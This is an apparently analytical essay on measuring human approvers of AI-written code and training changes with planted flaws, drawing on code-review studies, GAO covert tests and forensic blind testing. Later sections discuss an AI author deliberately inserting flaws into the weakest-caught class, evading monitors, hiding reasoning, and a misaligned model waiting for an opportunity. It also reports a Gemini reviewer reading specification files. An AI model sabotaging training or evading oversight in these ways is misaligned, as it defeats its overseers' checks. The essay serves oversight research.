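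The figure may not hold for the code that Anthropic merges today. The company describes the old bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code and also reviews it. If Claude overlooks the same things in both roles, it will catch fewer of its own bugs than of the engineers'. Zhou's pipeline provides a little evidence against this. In five trials where models from a single company both wrote and reviewed a tool, the reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, at least as many as when another company's model wrote the code.

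A more direct way to look for blind spots is to plant bugs that a reviewer can recognise only with specialist knowledge. Zietsman (2026) did this in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one bug in each, and an AI model reviewed every function five times.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap year rule wrong, and Claude caught all of them every time. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that an older reviewer also found bugs in all 15 pieces of code that the developers had tampered with, though the developers call those bugs relatively easy. An organisation that plants only familiar mistakes will learn little about its automated reviewer.

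The second experiment used code that broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught three of these bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the last, a method of estimating interest rates that bond markets don't use. In all five runs it judged the method correct and instead questioned whether the data was sorted.

In the third experiment, Zietsman gave five more specialist bugs to four AI reviewers. One bug broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in all 20 runs. Another swapped the fuel reserves that jets and piston aircraft must carry. Claude's review presented the swapped figures as the official rule in every run, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time. A reviewer from another company can therefore help, but not if both models lack knowledge of the rule.

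These experiments are too small to give useful catch rates, and Zietsman designed the bugs to show this kind of failure. But a laboratory will have many rules that no public text contains, such as how often a training run must pause for safety tests, and no model can have learned those from public training data. The obvious remedy is to give the automated reviewer the written rule. In the second set of functions, Zietsman had to remove comments that stated the conventions, because a reviewer could find the bug just by comparing the code with the comment.

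Zietsman also had to repeat Gemini's reviews after finding that the model had read the experiment's specification files, which described the correct behaviour. The sealed record of a planted-flaw test should therefore be inaccessible to the automated reviewer as well as the approver.

Adding more AI reviewers may help less than adding a person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. People and AI reviewers each found things the other missed, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human had made. The AI reviewers' typical weaknesses included losing track of details across long documents and having a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions.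 The
 second weakness fits Zietsman's results. The papers contained no planted errors, so the overlap figures do not measure what share of flaws reviewers catch.

### Whether AI comments help people catch more

An approver who sees AI comments could catch more flaws because the comments point them out, or fewer because the approver stops looking elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, one to seven in each. About 70% of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

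The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers it was generated automatically.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
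|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines of code that drew comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. They reached 50%, adding only 8 percentage points. This may be partly because the problems GPT-4 missed were harder for people too. But the developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, and together they commented on fewer parts of the code than those who worked alone.

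The experiment was small, so GPT-4's comments could have lowered a 50% catch rate to about 33% or raised it to about 66%. The differences in time could also be due to chance, though they don't suggest that the comments saved time. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one would probably leave the developers less to find.

The complete review contained no false claims, so a developer who accepted all of it unread would also have scored the 100% in the last column. To find out whether reviewers check AI comments, a tester has to include some that are wrong.

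OpenAI had combined people with an AI critic in earlier work on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than other contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

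The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. On natural bugs, these contractors wrote more complete reviews than contractors without help, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They deleted its comments more often than they added new ones, and in this experiment they were more useful for removing false alarms than for finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

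In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported one, a contractor reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had a serious problem. Without such comments, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comments probably helped, but the comparison overstates their effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

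How the software presents AI help also matters. In the fact-checking experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted people when the verdict was wrong. Some other forms of help did not have this effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to defer every time, and a human in the loop might then add nothing. An automated reviewer could therefore show the approver a suspicious line and the evidence without its verdict.

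A correct comment from an automated reviewer stops a flaw only if somebody acts on it. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. The AI suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have ignored good ones. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody knew in advance which suggestions were right. Testers who plant flaws know what the flaws are, so they can check whether the approver ignored a correct comment.

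Automated review has not clearly made the workload easier to manage either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the number of proposed changes. Teams that were already struggling may have adopted AI review sooner, which would hide some of the benefit.

### Scoring each stage alone

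Testers can measure the automated reviewer by giving it planted flaws and clean controls, with no person involved. This is cheap enough to repeat whenever the reviewer changes, since Zhou's whole benchmark cost $259 in model fees.

The approver is harder to measure, because their decision may depend on what the automated reviewer has written. Testers need proposals of four kinds:

| Proposal | Automated reviewer | What testers learn about the approver |
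|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Points out the flaw | Whether they act on a correct warning |
| Planted flaw | Finds nothing wrong | Whether they find the flaw themselves |
| Clean control | Objects | Whether they overrule a false alarm |
| Clean control | Finds nothing wrong | How often they reject sound work unprompted |

An approver can do well on one kind of case and badly on another. An approver who always follows the automated reviewer will act on every correct warning but find none of the flaws it misses. If the reviewer is as strict as Zhou's, the approver will also reject more than half of the sound changes. An approver who is tired of false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings too. In the Northeastern University experiment with coding agents that tried to steal data, nine developers merged the harmful code despite a correct warning.

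The flaws that the automated reviewer misses are the most informative, since only the person can stop them. Testers can find these flaws by running the reviewer on a large set of candidates and keeping the ones it passes. Because its verdicts vary, they should run it several times on each candidate. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This makes the bugs subtler, but the critic will still catch many of them on most attempts. To test an approver, it is better to keep only flaws that the reviewer misses every time.

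Some of the remaining candidates will not be real flaws. In *Tampered ML*, experts accepted as real only 66% of the planted flaws that three strong models had all failed to spot. If an automated reviewer misses 20% of candidates and experts accept two-thirds of those, the testers need about 600 candidates to get 80 usable flaws.

The testers can also use those 80 flaws to find out whether the automated reviewer's approval makes people less careful. They could randomly choose 40 to show with the reviewer's genuine report that it found nothing wrong, and show the other 40 with no AI review. Suppose approvers catch 24 of the 40 without the report (60%) and 14 of the 40 with it (35%). If the decisions are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the report probably made approvers less careful.

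The automated reviewer may still be worth having. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 flaws and approvers act on all its warnings. If approvers catch 35% of the other 20, the two together stop 87 flaws. If approvers caught 60% of them, as they do without the report, the total would be 92. Unless approvers could stop more than 87 without any AI help, the organisation should keep the automated reviewer and try to help approvers catch the five extra flaws they miss when they have its report.

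Testers can do this by showing the AI review only after the approver has written their own, as Tufano and colleagues recommend. They would then get two results from each planted flaw, one before the approver saw the AI comments and one after. If an approver stops 30 of 60 flaws at first and 45 after reading the comments, the comments account for the additional 15. The first figure may still be lower than it would be without an automated reviewer, because people who know a second check is coming may put less effort into the first.

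## What a catch rate would show about approval of AI-designed training changes

Suppose an approver caught 30 of 40 planted flaws, and the organisation wants to conclude that this person stops about 75% of the natural flaws in AI-designed training changes. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The approver catches about 75% of flaws like the planted ones.
2. Natural flaws are about as hard to see as planted ones.
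3. The approver behaves the same when nobody is testing them.
4. The months after the test resemble the test period.

The confidence interval addresses the first premise and puts the true catch rate between 59% and 87%. Planting more flaws would narrow that range but wouldn't support the other three premises, which are all harder to defend for reviewing training changes than for screening airport bags.

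### Flaws that are not visible in the proposal

Artificial faults in ordinary code differ from real ones, and neural networks make the comparison harder. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), which discusses image-recognition models, describes ensuring that faults put into such a network are as hard to detect as real ones as a complicated problem. A training change may produce no detectable fault until the model has been trained.

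OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI first saw the habit clearly after releasing GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause.

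An approver who read a proposal for this reward would presumably have seen a request for a playful style and nothing about goblins. Testers can't plant a side effect that nobody can predict, so they could instead check whether the approver asks for a short trial run and looks at which answers the reward favours, and count that request as a catch.

Harm can also come from combining changes that are each sound. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. It usually tests small training adjustments separately and then combines them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but together they probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. An approver with a perfect catch rate on single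 proposals could have approved them all.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same problem with training data, where each item can look harmless while the whole set teaches the model something bad. Testers could plant three proposals that are individually sound but harmful together. But if each goes to a different approver, nobody can catch the flaw, and the result reflects how the organisation divides the work.

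Some natural flaws are easy to see but lie outside what the approver checks. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. The error affected about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. It also affected two earlier models. A model that earns reward for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out of that reasoning, so researchers can no longer rely on the text to spot bad intentions. Anthropic checks its training tasks beforehand and has fixed numerous problems that way, but it knows that some got through and has not measured how well the check works.

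*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that someone who knew the reward code should not see the model's reasoning would probably have caught the error by inspecting 100 random samples of the code's input. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of 100 samples missing it is about one in 4,000. An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode. Redwood guesses that many groups were writing training tasks and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, a careful reader of one group's proposals could easily have missed a flaw that was obvious in the data.

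The AI author's checks change the mix of flaws too. Suppose the AI author makes 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and its checks remove 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. The approver catches 95% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 62.5%. But 80 of the 90 natural flaws that reach the approver are hard, so the approver would catch only about 34 of the 90, or 37%. Testers can reduce this problem by putting every planted flaw through the author's checks and using only those the checks miss.

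### An objection has to stop the change

Covert planting partly supports the third premise, because approvers can't treat planted proposals differently if they can't recognise them. Approvers may still become more lenient when planting stops and flaws become rarer, or defer more to an AI system whose proposals keep turning out well. A real proposal also often has a team waiting for it, which is a difference that good disguise can't remove.

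Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model's evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were judging a finished model, not a proposed training change, but an approver with only a vague suspicion could be overruled in the same way.

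Those experts would have scored badly on a planted-flaw test, since "slightly off" does not identify a flaw. Even if it had counted as a catch, the update went out despite their objection. An organisation should therefore record how often someone overrules an approver's objection to a real proposal. It also needs to know what share of changes reach an approver. At Anthropic, human review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. If approvers see 90% of flawed changes, catch 75% of those, and managers uphold 80% of their objections, the process stops 54% of flawed changes.

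### When the AI author changes

The fourth premise holds only for a short time. In November 2026, a single issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A covert test that plants flaws slowly can take eight months or more, and the AI system that writes the proposals could change several times before the test ends. A new model may stop making the kinds of mistakes the testers planted and start making others.

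The pace of work may also change. Zvi reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had warned investors it might be about to meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. An approver who did well with 20 proposals a week may do badly with 100, even if the proposals are no harder.

A new Anthropic rule could leave time for a retest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve the capabilities of later models. In those two weeks, testers could have the new model write proposals, find the flaws in them and show the proposals to approvers.

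But even at the highest planting rate in the earlier example, 53 flaws in three months, each approver would see only about eight. That would be enough to detect a collapse in an approver's catch rate, but not a moderate decline. Approvers might also be able to tell the new model's proposals from the old one's, so the testers would have to disguise the difference.

### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

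Suppose that testers have planted flaws of several kinds, and that a share *w* of all natural flaws belongs to those kinds. The approver catches a share *c* of the tested kinds and an unknown share *u* of the others. Altogether, the approver catches

*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

of natural flaws. If people are no better at catching the untested kinds than the tested ones, *u* is somewhere between zero and *c*. Let *w* be 60%. An approver with a *c* of 90% then catches between 54% and 90% of natural flaws, while one with a *c* of 10% catches between 6% and 10%.

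The low score is nearly conclusive, whatever the untested flaws are like. The high score shows that the approver pays attention and knows about the kinds of flaw in the test, but it leaves a range of 36 points. Planting more flaws of the same kinds won't narrow that range, and in practice it is even wider because nobody knows *w*.

Showing that an approver misses most flaws of some kind also takes fewer planted flaws than showing that they miss almost none, which takes hundreds. If an approver catches two of 20, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so they very probably miss most flaws of that kind.

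This reasoning works best if the planted flaws are easy to spot. An approver who misses 18 very subtle flaws might still stop most ordinary ones, so *u* could be higher than *c*. The flaws should also be serious, because an approver may notice a trivial one and reasonably let it pass.

The kinds of flaw that no reviewer catches are a problem even when testers know about them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI systems reviewed research papers with 100 planted errors, and every system missed the same seven. One of the seven was the removal of a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that suited them. Nothing left in the text was wrong, so a reviewer could catch the error only by noticing that the statement was missing.

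The same study considers using catch rates to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers, much as Mills's formula does for programs. But if reviewers never catch a certain kind of error, they will find no examples whether there are none or hundreds, so their results can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The test leaves out flaws that no tester could think of, and these may become more common as AI systems improve. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in November 2026 that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people could no longer understand its decisions, according to Business Standard. Testers also need to understand a training change to invent realistic flaws for it.

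Testers can get some evidence about unfamiliar flaws by holding a few kinds back from approvers at first. Suppose an approver catches 90% of flaws of kinds they have seen before, but only 45% of flaws of kinds they haven't. The 45% is a better guide to how often they would catch a flaw nobody expected, though it is probably still too high, because a tester was able to think of those flaws.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate flaws

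All of this assumes that the AI author makes honest mistakes, but an AI system might also put a flaw into a proposal on purpose and try to get it approved. Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview covers harmful actions such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the data for future models, and it leaves out honest mistakes. An organisation that plants flaws should also separate honest mistakes from sabotage by the AI, because it needs a different measure for each.

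Suppose an approver has these catch rates:

| Class of flaw | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Leaked test data | 95% |
| Unfair comparison | 85% |
| Metric that does not match the claim | 80% |
| Reward for the wrong thing | 70% |
| Weakened safety practice | 20% |

The average catch rate is 70%, so if the author's mistakes are spread evenly over the five classes, the approver will stop 70% of them, and every extra catch makes the result better. In *Conversation with Kip Hawley, TSA Administrator (Part 1)*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of food contaminants, where removing 90% of the particles makes people 90% safer.

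An author who inserts flaws deliberately can put them all in the last class and get 80% of them approved, even if the approver's catch rate for leaked data rises to 100%. To guard against such an author, the organisation should look at the lowest catch rate rather than the 70% average.

However, the lowest of several measured catch rates can easily be below the true rate by chance. If an approver's true catch rate is 75% in each of five classes and they see eight flaws from each, there is a 45% chance that they will catch four or fewer in at least one class. Testers should retest the class with the lowest rate, using new flaws, before concluding that the approver is weak there.

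The AI author also has to find out which class of flaw the approver is worst at catching. Anthropic knows of gaps in its automated monitors for harmful actions by its models, but thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit them because it doesn't know about them and gets no feedback on its attempts. Approval of training changes offers less of this protection, because an AI author normally sees which proposals the approver rejects, and why. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor for cheating during training caught about 90% of the test cases, but fewer after a model with access to the monitor's reasoning had repeatedly rewritten them. The AI author should therefore not have access to the catch rates for each class or to the sealed record.

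### When a fair chance of being caught is enough

A low catch rate may still deter an author who inserts flaws on purpose. Schneier (2008), in *The Two Classes of Airport Contraband*, argues that airport screeners don't have to find every gun. Someone caught with a gun will have to deal with the police, so no terrorist will base a plot on smuggling one if there is a decent chance of getting caught. But screeners who find a large bottle of liquid throw it away and let the passenger through. A terrorist with a liquid explosive could keep coming back with another bottle, so the screeners would have to catch every one.

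A small calculation shows how much depends on the penalty. Suppose an attacker gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* by getting caught, and that the chance of getting caught is *p*. On average, an attempt stops being worthwhile when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If an attacker would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the expected gain from trying. If the loss and the gain are equal, the chance has to be 50%. If the attacker loses nothing by getting caught, it should keep trying unless detection is certain.

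Deterrence can fail at very low catch rates even when the penalty is harsh. Screeners missed 67 of 70 weapons in the covert tests. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, called this result bad because people can build a plot around a failure rate that high. To deter an attempt with three catches in 70, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 22 times the gain from getting through.

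Readers of Schneier's blog raised two objections that also matter for AI systems. One pointed out that a group can send many people with guns and needs only a few to get through. Another doubted that the risk of arrest would deter attackers who are ready to die.

Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because an author that doesn't know its proposal is flawed has no reason to hold it back. It also doesn't stop an author that adds flaws deliberately if the approver only returns the proposal with a comment, because the author can try again. Even with a 95% catch rate, an author that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one flaw through.

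The risk of getting caught deters an AI system only if the consequences would set back its goals. The organisation could bar the system from training work, re-examine everything it has proposed and replace it with a different model. If the organisation only ends the session in which it found the flaw, other copies of the same model can keep trying. If it withdraws every copy, one failed attempt ends the chance for all of them. But replacement may not deter a model whose goals concern only the present task.

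Punishing a model through training is riskier. Redwood Research warns that training against the cheating developers notice may push a model towards cheating they are less likely to notice. The catch rate would then fall as the model learned what the approver catches.

Successful deterrence would also be hard to recognise. Anthropic considers it possible in principle that a misaligned model would decide it couldn't risk getting caught, and would therefore do nothing harmful or only things that go unnoticed for many months. A year without a deliberate flaw could mean that the model designing the changes is harmless or is waiting for a better opportunity.

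A modest catch rate can still expose an author that tries repeatedly. If it submits ten deliberate flaws in the class with a 20% catch rate, and the approver's decisions are independent, the approver has an 89% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic relies on a similar argument for its monitoring. If a model decides separately at each of several opportunities whether to attack, it is less likely to attack exactly once than to attack either never or at least twice.

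Catching one flaw helps only if someone recognises it as deliberate and reviews the author's other changes. A reversed condition in a data filter looks the same whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models, and acknowledges that they may miss subtle cases without clear evidence. The review also comes too late if earlier flaws have already done irreversible damage.

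### Four results and what they would justify

The right response to a catch rate also depends on the false rejection rate. The table gives four invented results for plain, serious flaws, and how many of 990 sound changes each approver would reject.

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sound changes rejected | What the result would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 50 | Trust, for the kinds of flaw tested |
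| 90% | 50% | 495 | Fewer changes per approver, as a trial |
| 10% | 3% | 30 | Treating the approval as a formality |
| 15% | 50% | 495 | Retraining |

If reviewers catch 90% of the planted flaws and reject few sound changes, the organisation can treat their approval as a safeguard against unintentional mistakes of the kinds tested, until the AI author or the workload changes. It should not rely on approval alone when a change's effects appear only after training, or when the AI may be introducing flaws deliberately.

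An approver who catches 90% of planted flaws but rejects half the sound changes used as controls may be short of time and rejecting whatever they don't understand. The organisation should first check that the controls had no flaws, and then give the approver half as many changes to review for a month. If false rejections fall and the catch rate holds, time was probably the problem. If both rates stay the same, the approver may need training in what sound proposals look like.

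Overload is a plausible cause where AI systems write much of the code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, followed 22,000 developers as their teams adopted AI. The median review took more than five times as long, and the number of incidents per proposed change more than tripled. These figures come from a vendor and don't show that a lighter workload would reverse the trend, so an organisation should run the trial before it hires more approvers.

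If an approver catches 10% of plain flaws and rejects almost nothing, the organisation should treat the approval as a formality. It can keep the signature to record who was responsible, but it should hold back any change that has no other adequate safeguard. A lighter workload may also help, since approvers who are short of time may approve changes they haven't read. If the catch rate rises to 60% when they review half as many changes, their approval again has some value as a check.

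Someone who misses 85% of the flaws and rejects half the sound changes is judging proposals by the wrong things, such as how clearly the AI system wrote the description. More time is unlikely to help. The reasons they give for rejections should show what they are looking for, which gives retraining a starting point. Until retraining works, their approval is no safeguard, and it is worse than a formality because they also block sound changes. An approver who rejects half of all proposals looks strict, so the organisation could easily overlook the problem without planted flaws.

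## Who plants the flaws, who is told, and what follows a miss

Whoever runs a planted-flaw test can influence the score, for example by choosing easy flaws or letting approvers know when the test will happen. A developer could run the test itself, hire an auditor, or face an inspector sent by a government or under a treaty. GAO, the congressional auditor behind the airport reports, has also tested officials who approve applications. Their work is more like approving training changes than baggage screening is.

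### Applicants who did not exist

GAO has repeatedly applied for subsidised health insurance under the Affordable Care Act in the names of invented people. The applications go to an online marketplace, run by the federal government or a state, which is supposed to verify details such as identity, citizenship and income. GAO reported the results for 2014 in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015), for 2015 in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016), for 2016 in a second 2016 report with the same main title, and for the latest tests in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025).

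| Coverage year | Fictitious applications | Approved at first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 11 | The marketplace ended coverage for six in 2015, then restored it for five |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | No later outcome reported |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 | Three policies never started because payments failed; one applicant later lost coverage |
| Late 2024 | 4 | 4 | All four received coverage for November and December |
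| 2025 | 20 | 19 | 18 still had coverage in September |

GAO dropped the twentieth application in 2025 when the insurance broker stopped replying; nobody had refused it. Subsidies for the 18 applicants who still had coverage came to more than $10,000 a month.

The law requires marketplaces to approve applicants while they resolve mismatches with government records, so an initial approval isn't always a mistake. What happens afterwards is a better test. In 2016, GAO withheld every requested document for three applicants, and only one of them lost coverage. Officials told GAO during the 2015 tests that staff questioned documents only if someone had obviously altered them, so a neat forgery would pass. In late 2024, the federal marketplace told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from the documents they had sent, but GAO hadn't sent any. A record of a completed check is weak evidence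 that anyone did the check.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal marketplace, implemented six of eight recommendations that GAO made in early 2016. One was to assess the risk of fraud. The resulting 2018 assessment mentioned GAO's successful forgeries but still rated the risk of forged documents as low, a rating meant for problems that were very rare or had never come up. In October 2024, CMS began requiring verifiable Social Security numbers on applications that brokers submitted through certain websites. Two brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre about GAO's invalid numbers, and the applications went through anyway.

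GAO got nearly all its fictitious applicants approved in 2025, as it had in 2014. An organisation should plant the same kind of flaw again to check whether a fix has worked, because the number of recommendations it has implemented doesn't show that.

In July 2026, GAO reported that three state marketplaces had controls that the federal marketplace lacked, such as one-time passcodes to confirm that a consumer had agreed to a broker's changes. CMS had not yet decided whether to add new controls.

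All of GAO's applicants were fictitious, so its tests had no clean controls and can't show how often a marketplace turns away people who qualify. That error rate can matter a great deal. In autumn 2026, the federal government announced that it had cancelled 760,000 enrolments, citing fraud and improper sign-ups. According to KFF Health News' *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans*, CMS has already had to reinstate a small number of people, and it is unclear how many others lost valid coverage.

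### Licences for radioactive material

GAO's tests of licences for radioactive material led to quicker changes. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent one of them a licence after about four weeks. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them machines containing radioactive material. The investigators applied to a state regulator for the other company's licence, but withdrew the application when the regulator's staff said they would visit the company's office, which did not exist.

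NRC suspended its licensing programme until it could work out what to correct, according to GAO (2007). Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reported that an independent panel later pointed out that GAO's team had known every step of NRC's review, because NRC had published its guidance. The test was still fair, since a terrorist could have read the same guidance. An AI system that can read the approval checklist has a similar advantage, so some planted flaws should come from testers who have read it too.

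GAO tried again in 2015 with three companies, each with a rented but empty site. By then, NRC was telling its own offices and state regulators to visit every unknown applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials' questions during these visits kept two of the companies from getting a licence. The third company got one after an official accepted its assurances. White (2016), writing for NRC, explained that the staff who granted this licence had not completed all the required steps, while those who refused the other two had. The regulators revoked the licence and warned suppliers and the other states.

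GAO applied for a licence in a false name in the first half of 2015 and told NRC staff in October, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The real licence it received may therefore have stayed valid for months.

Five applications are too few to show whether approval improved between 2007 and 2015, but they suggest that visits were a useful check. A visit, or the prospect of one, stopped three of the companies. The other two got a licence, one without a visit and one after a careless visit. For a training change, the equivalent of a visit is running the code or looking at a sample of the data instead of relying on the description.

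In 2019, NRC updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants. A further proposed rule failed in 2024 because the commissioners split 2–2. Suppliers remained a weak point. One had told GAO in 2007 that it didn't check licences with NRC, and in a later test two vendors accepted a licence that GAO had forged. GAO paid them but refused the delivery. NRC learned of this test in March 2022, reminded licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before any transfer, and planned a rule change.

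### Blind cases in a crime laboratory

GAO tests other organisations from time to time, while the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, tests its own staff all year round. US crime laboratories must test their analysts regularly to keep their accreditation, but the analysts know when they are being tested, according to Houston Forensic Science Center (2016). In 2015, the Houston laboratory began adding invented cases to its ordinary work. Its quality division prepares the samples and knows the right answers.

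Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. An internal team can evidently hide most of its tests, even from people who know such tests exist.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 of the laboratory's blind cases. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol, so they worked like clean controls. The other 228 had one of five known concentrations, the lowest being the Texas legal limit for driving. The aim was to test the whole system, including the laboratory's policies and procedures as well as its analysts.

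The firearms section had no wrong results in 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. But examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive when the bullets or cartridge cases were known to match or not to match. Some of the evidence may have been too poor for a firm answer, but an error rate of zero still means less if people can decline to answer the hard questions.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents the programme, which by then covered six disciplines, as a source of the error rates that forensic science has lacked. An AI developer could build a similar record of how often its approvers catch planted flaws.

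### Three possible operators

The people who run the test could also have an interest in a good score. An outsider is more independent but needs more help getting access.

| Operator | Access it needs | What it could leak | How the developer could game the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test team | The review queue, ordinary author accounts and the hold before training, most of which it can get easily | Test dates and flaws, to colleagues | Choose easy flaws or publish only the good results |
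| A hired auditor | The same, plus approval logs and enough code to write realistic flaws | Unreleased training methods and the flaws that approvers miss | Warn approvers or hire an auditor known for easy tests |
| A government or treaty inspector | The same, with a legal right to demand it | The same secrets, possibly to a rival country | Warn approvers or put the best ones on duty for the tested weeks |

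GAO could test the licensing officials without anyone's help because any company can apply for a licence. Outsiders can't normally submit a training change to an AI developer, so an auditor or inspector needs insiders to set up an account, disguise the proposals and operate the hold. Any of these insiders could warn the approvers, so as few as possible should be involved, and none should manage the approvers.

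One of the people who know about the planted flaws should be able to call off an emergency response. An approver who finds a planted flaw may reasonably report sabotage, and the security team could then spend days investigating the AI system that supposedly wrote the proposal.

A treaty inspector has the hardest job, because a government may not let a foreigner read its companies' training code. The inspector could send a large set of general flaws, have the developer's staff adapt all of them to its code, and then choose at random which to plant. But the developer would know every possible flaw and could coach its approvers to catch them, so a high catch rate would prove little, though a low one would still be informative.

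An operator can look for signs of gaming in the ordinary approval logs. Approvers who know a test is under way will probably reject more proposals, both real and planted. Suppose they reject 16 of 200 real proposals in an ordinary week and 32 of 200 in a week with a test. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so the operator should ask what changed.

The logs also record who was on duty. Suppose one approver catches 90% of flaws and the rest catch 50%. If that approver normally handles a tenth of the proposals, the group catches 54%. A developer can raise the figure to 70% by giving that approver half the proposals during the test. The operator can correct for this by weighting each person's catch rate by their usual share of the work.

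The operator can check whether the flaws were too easy by testing outside experts on them, with the same tools and time limit as the developer's approvers. If the experts catch 95%, a 90% catch rate by the approvers is unremarkable.

Selective reporting is harder to detect afterwards. If approvers catch 60% of flaws on average, they have only a 5% chance of catching at least 16 out of 20. A developer that runs five such tests and publishes only the best has a 23% chance of reporting a catch rate of 80% or more. To prevent this, it should register every test with an outsider before the test begins.

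It is probably best for the developer's own team to plant flaws all year, as in Houston, while an auditor chooses some of the flaws and repeats some of the tests without warning. At airports, unannounced repeat tests showed that local testers' results were too good.

### The flawed Linux patches

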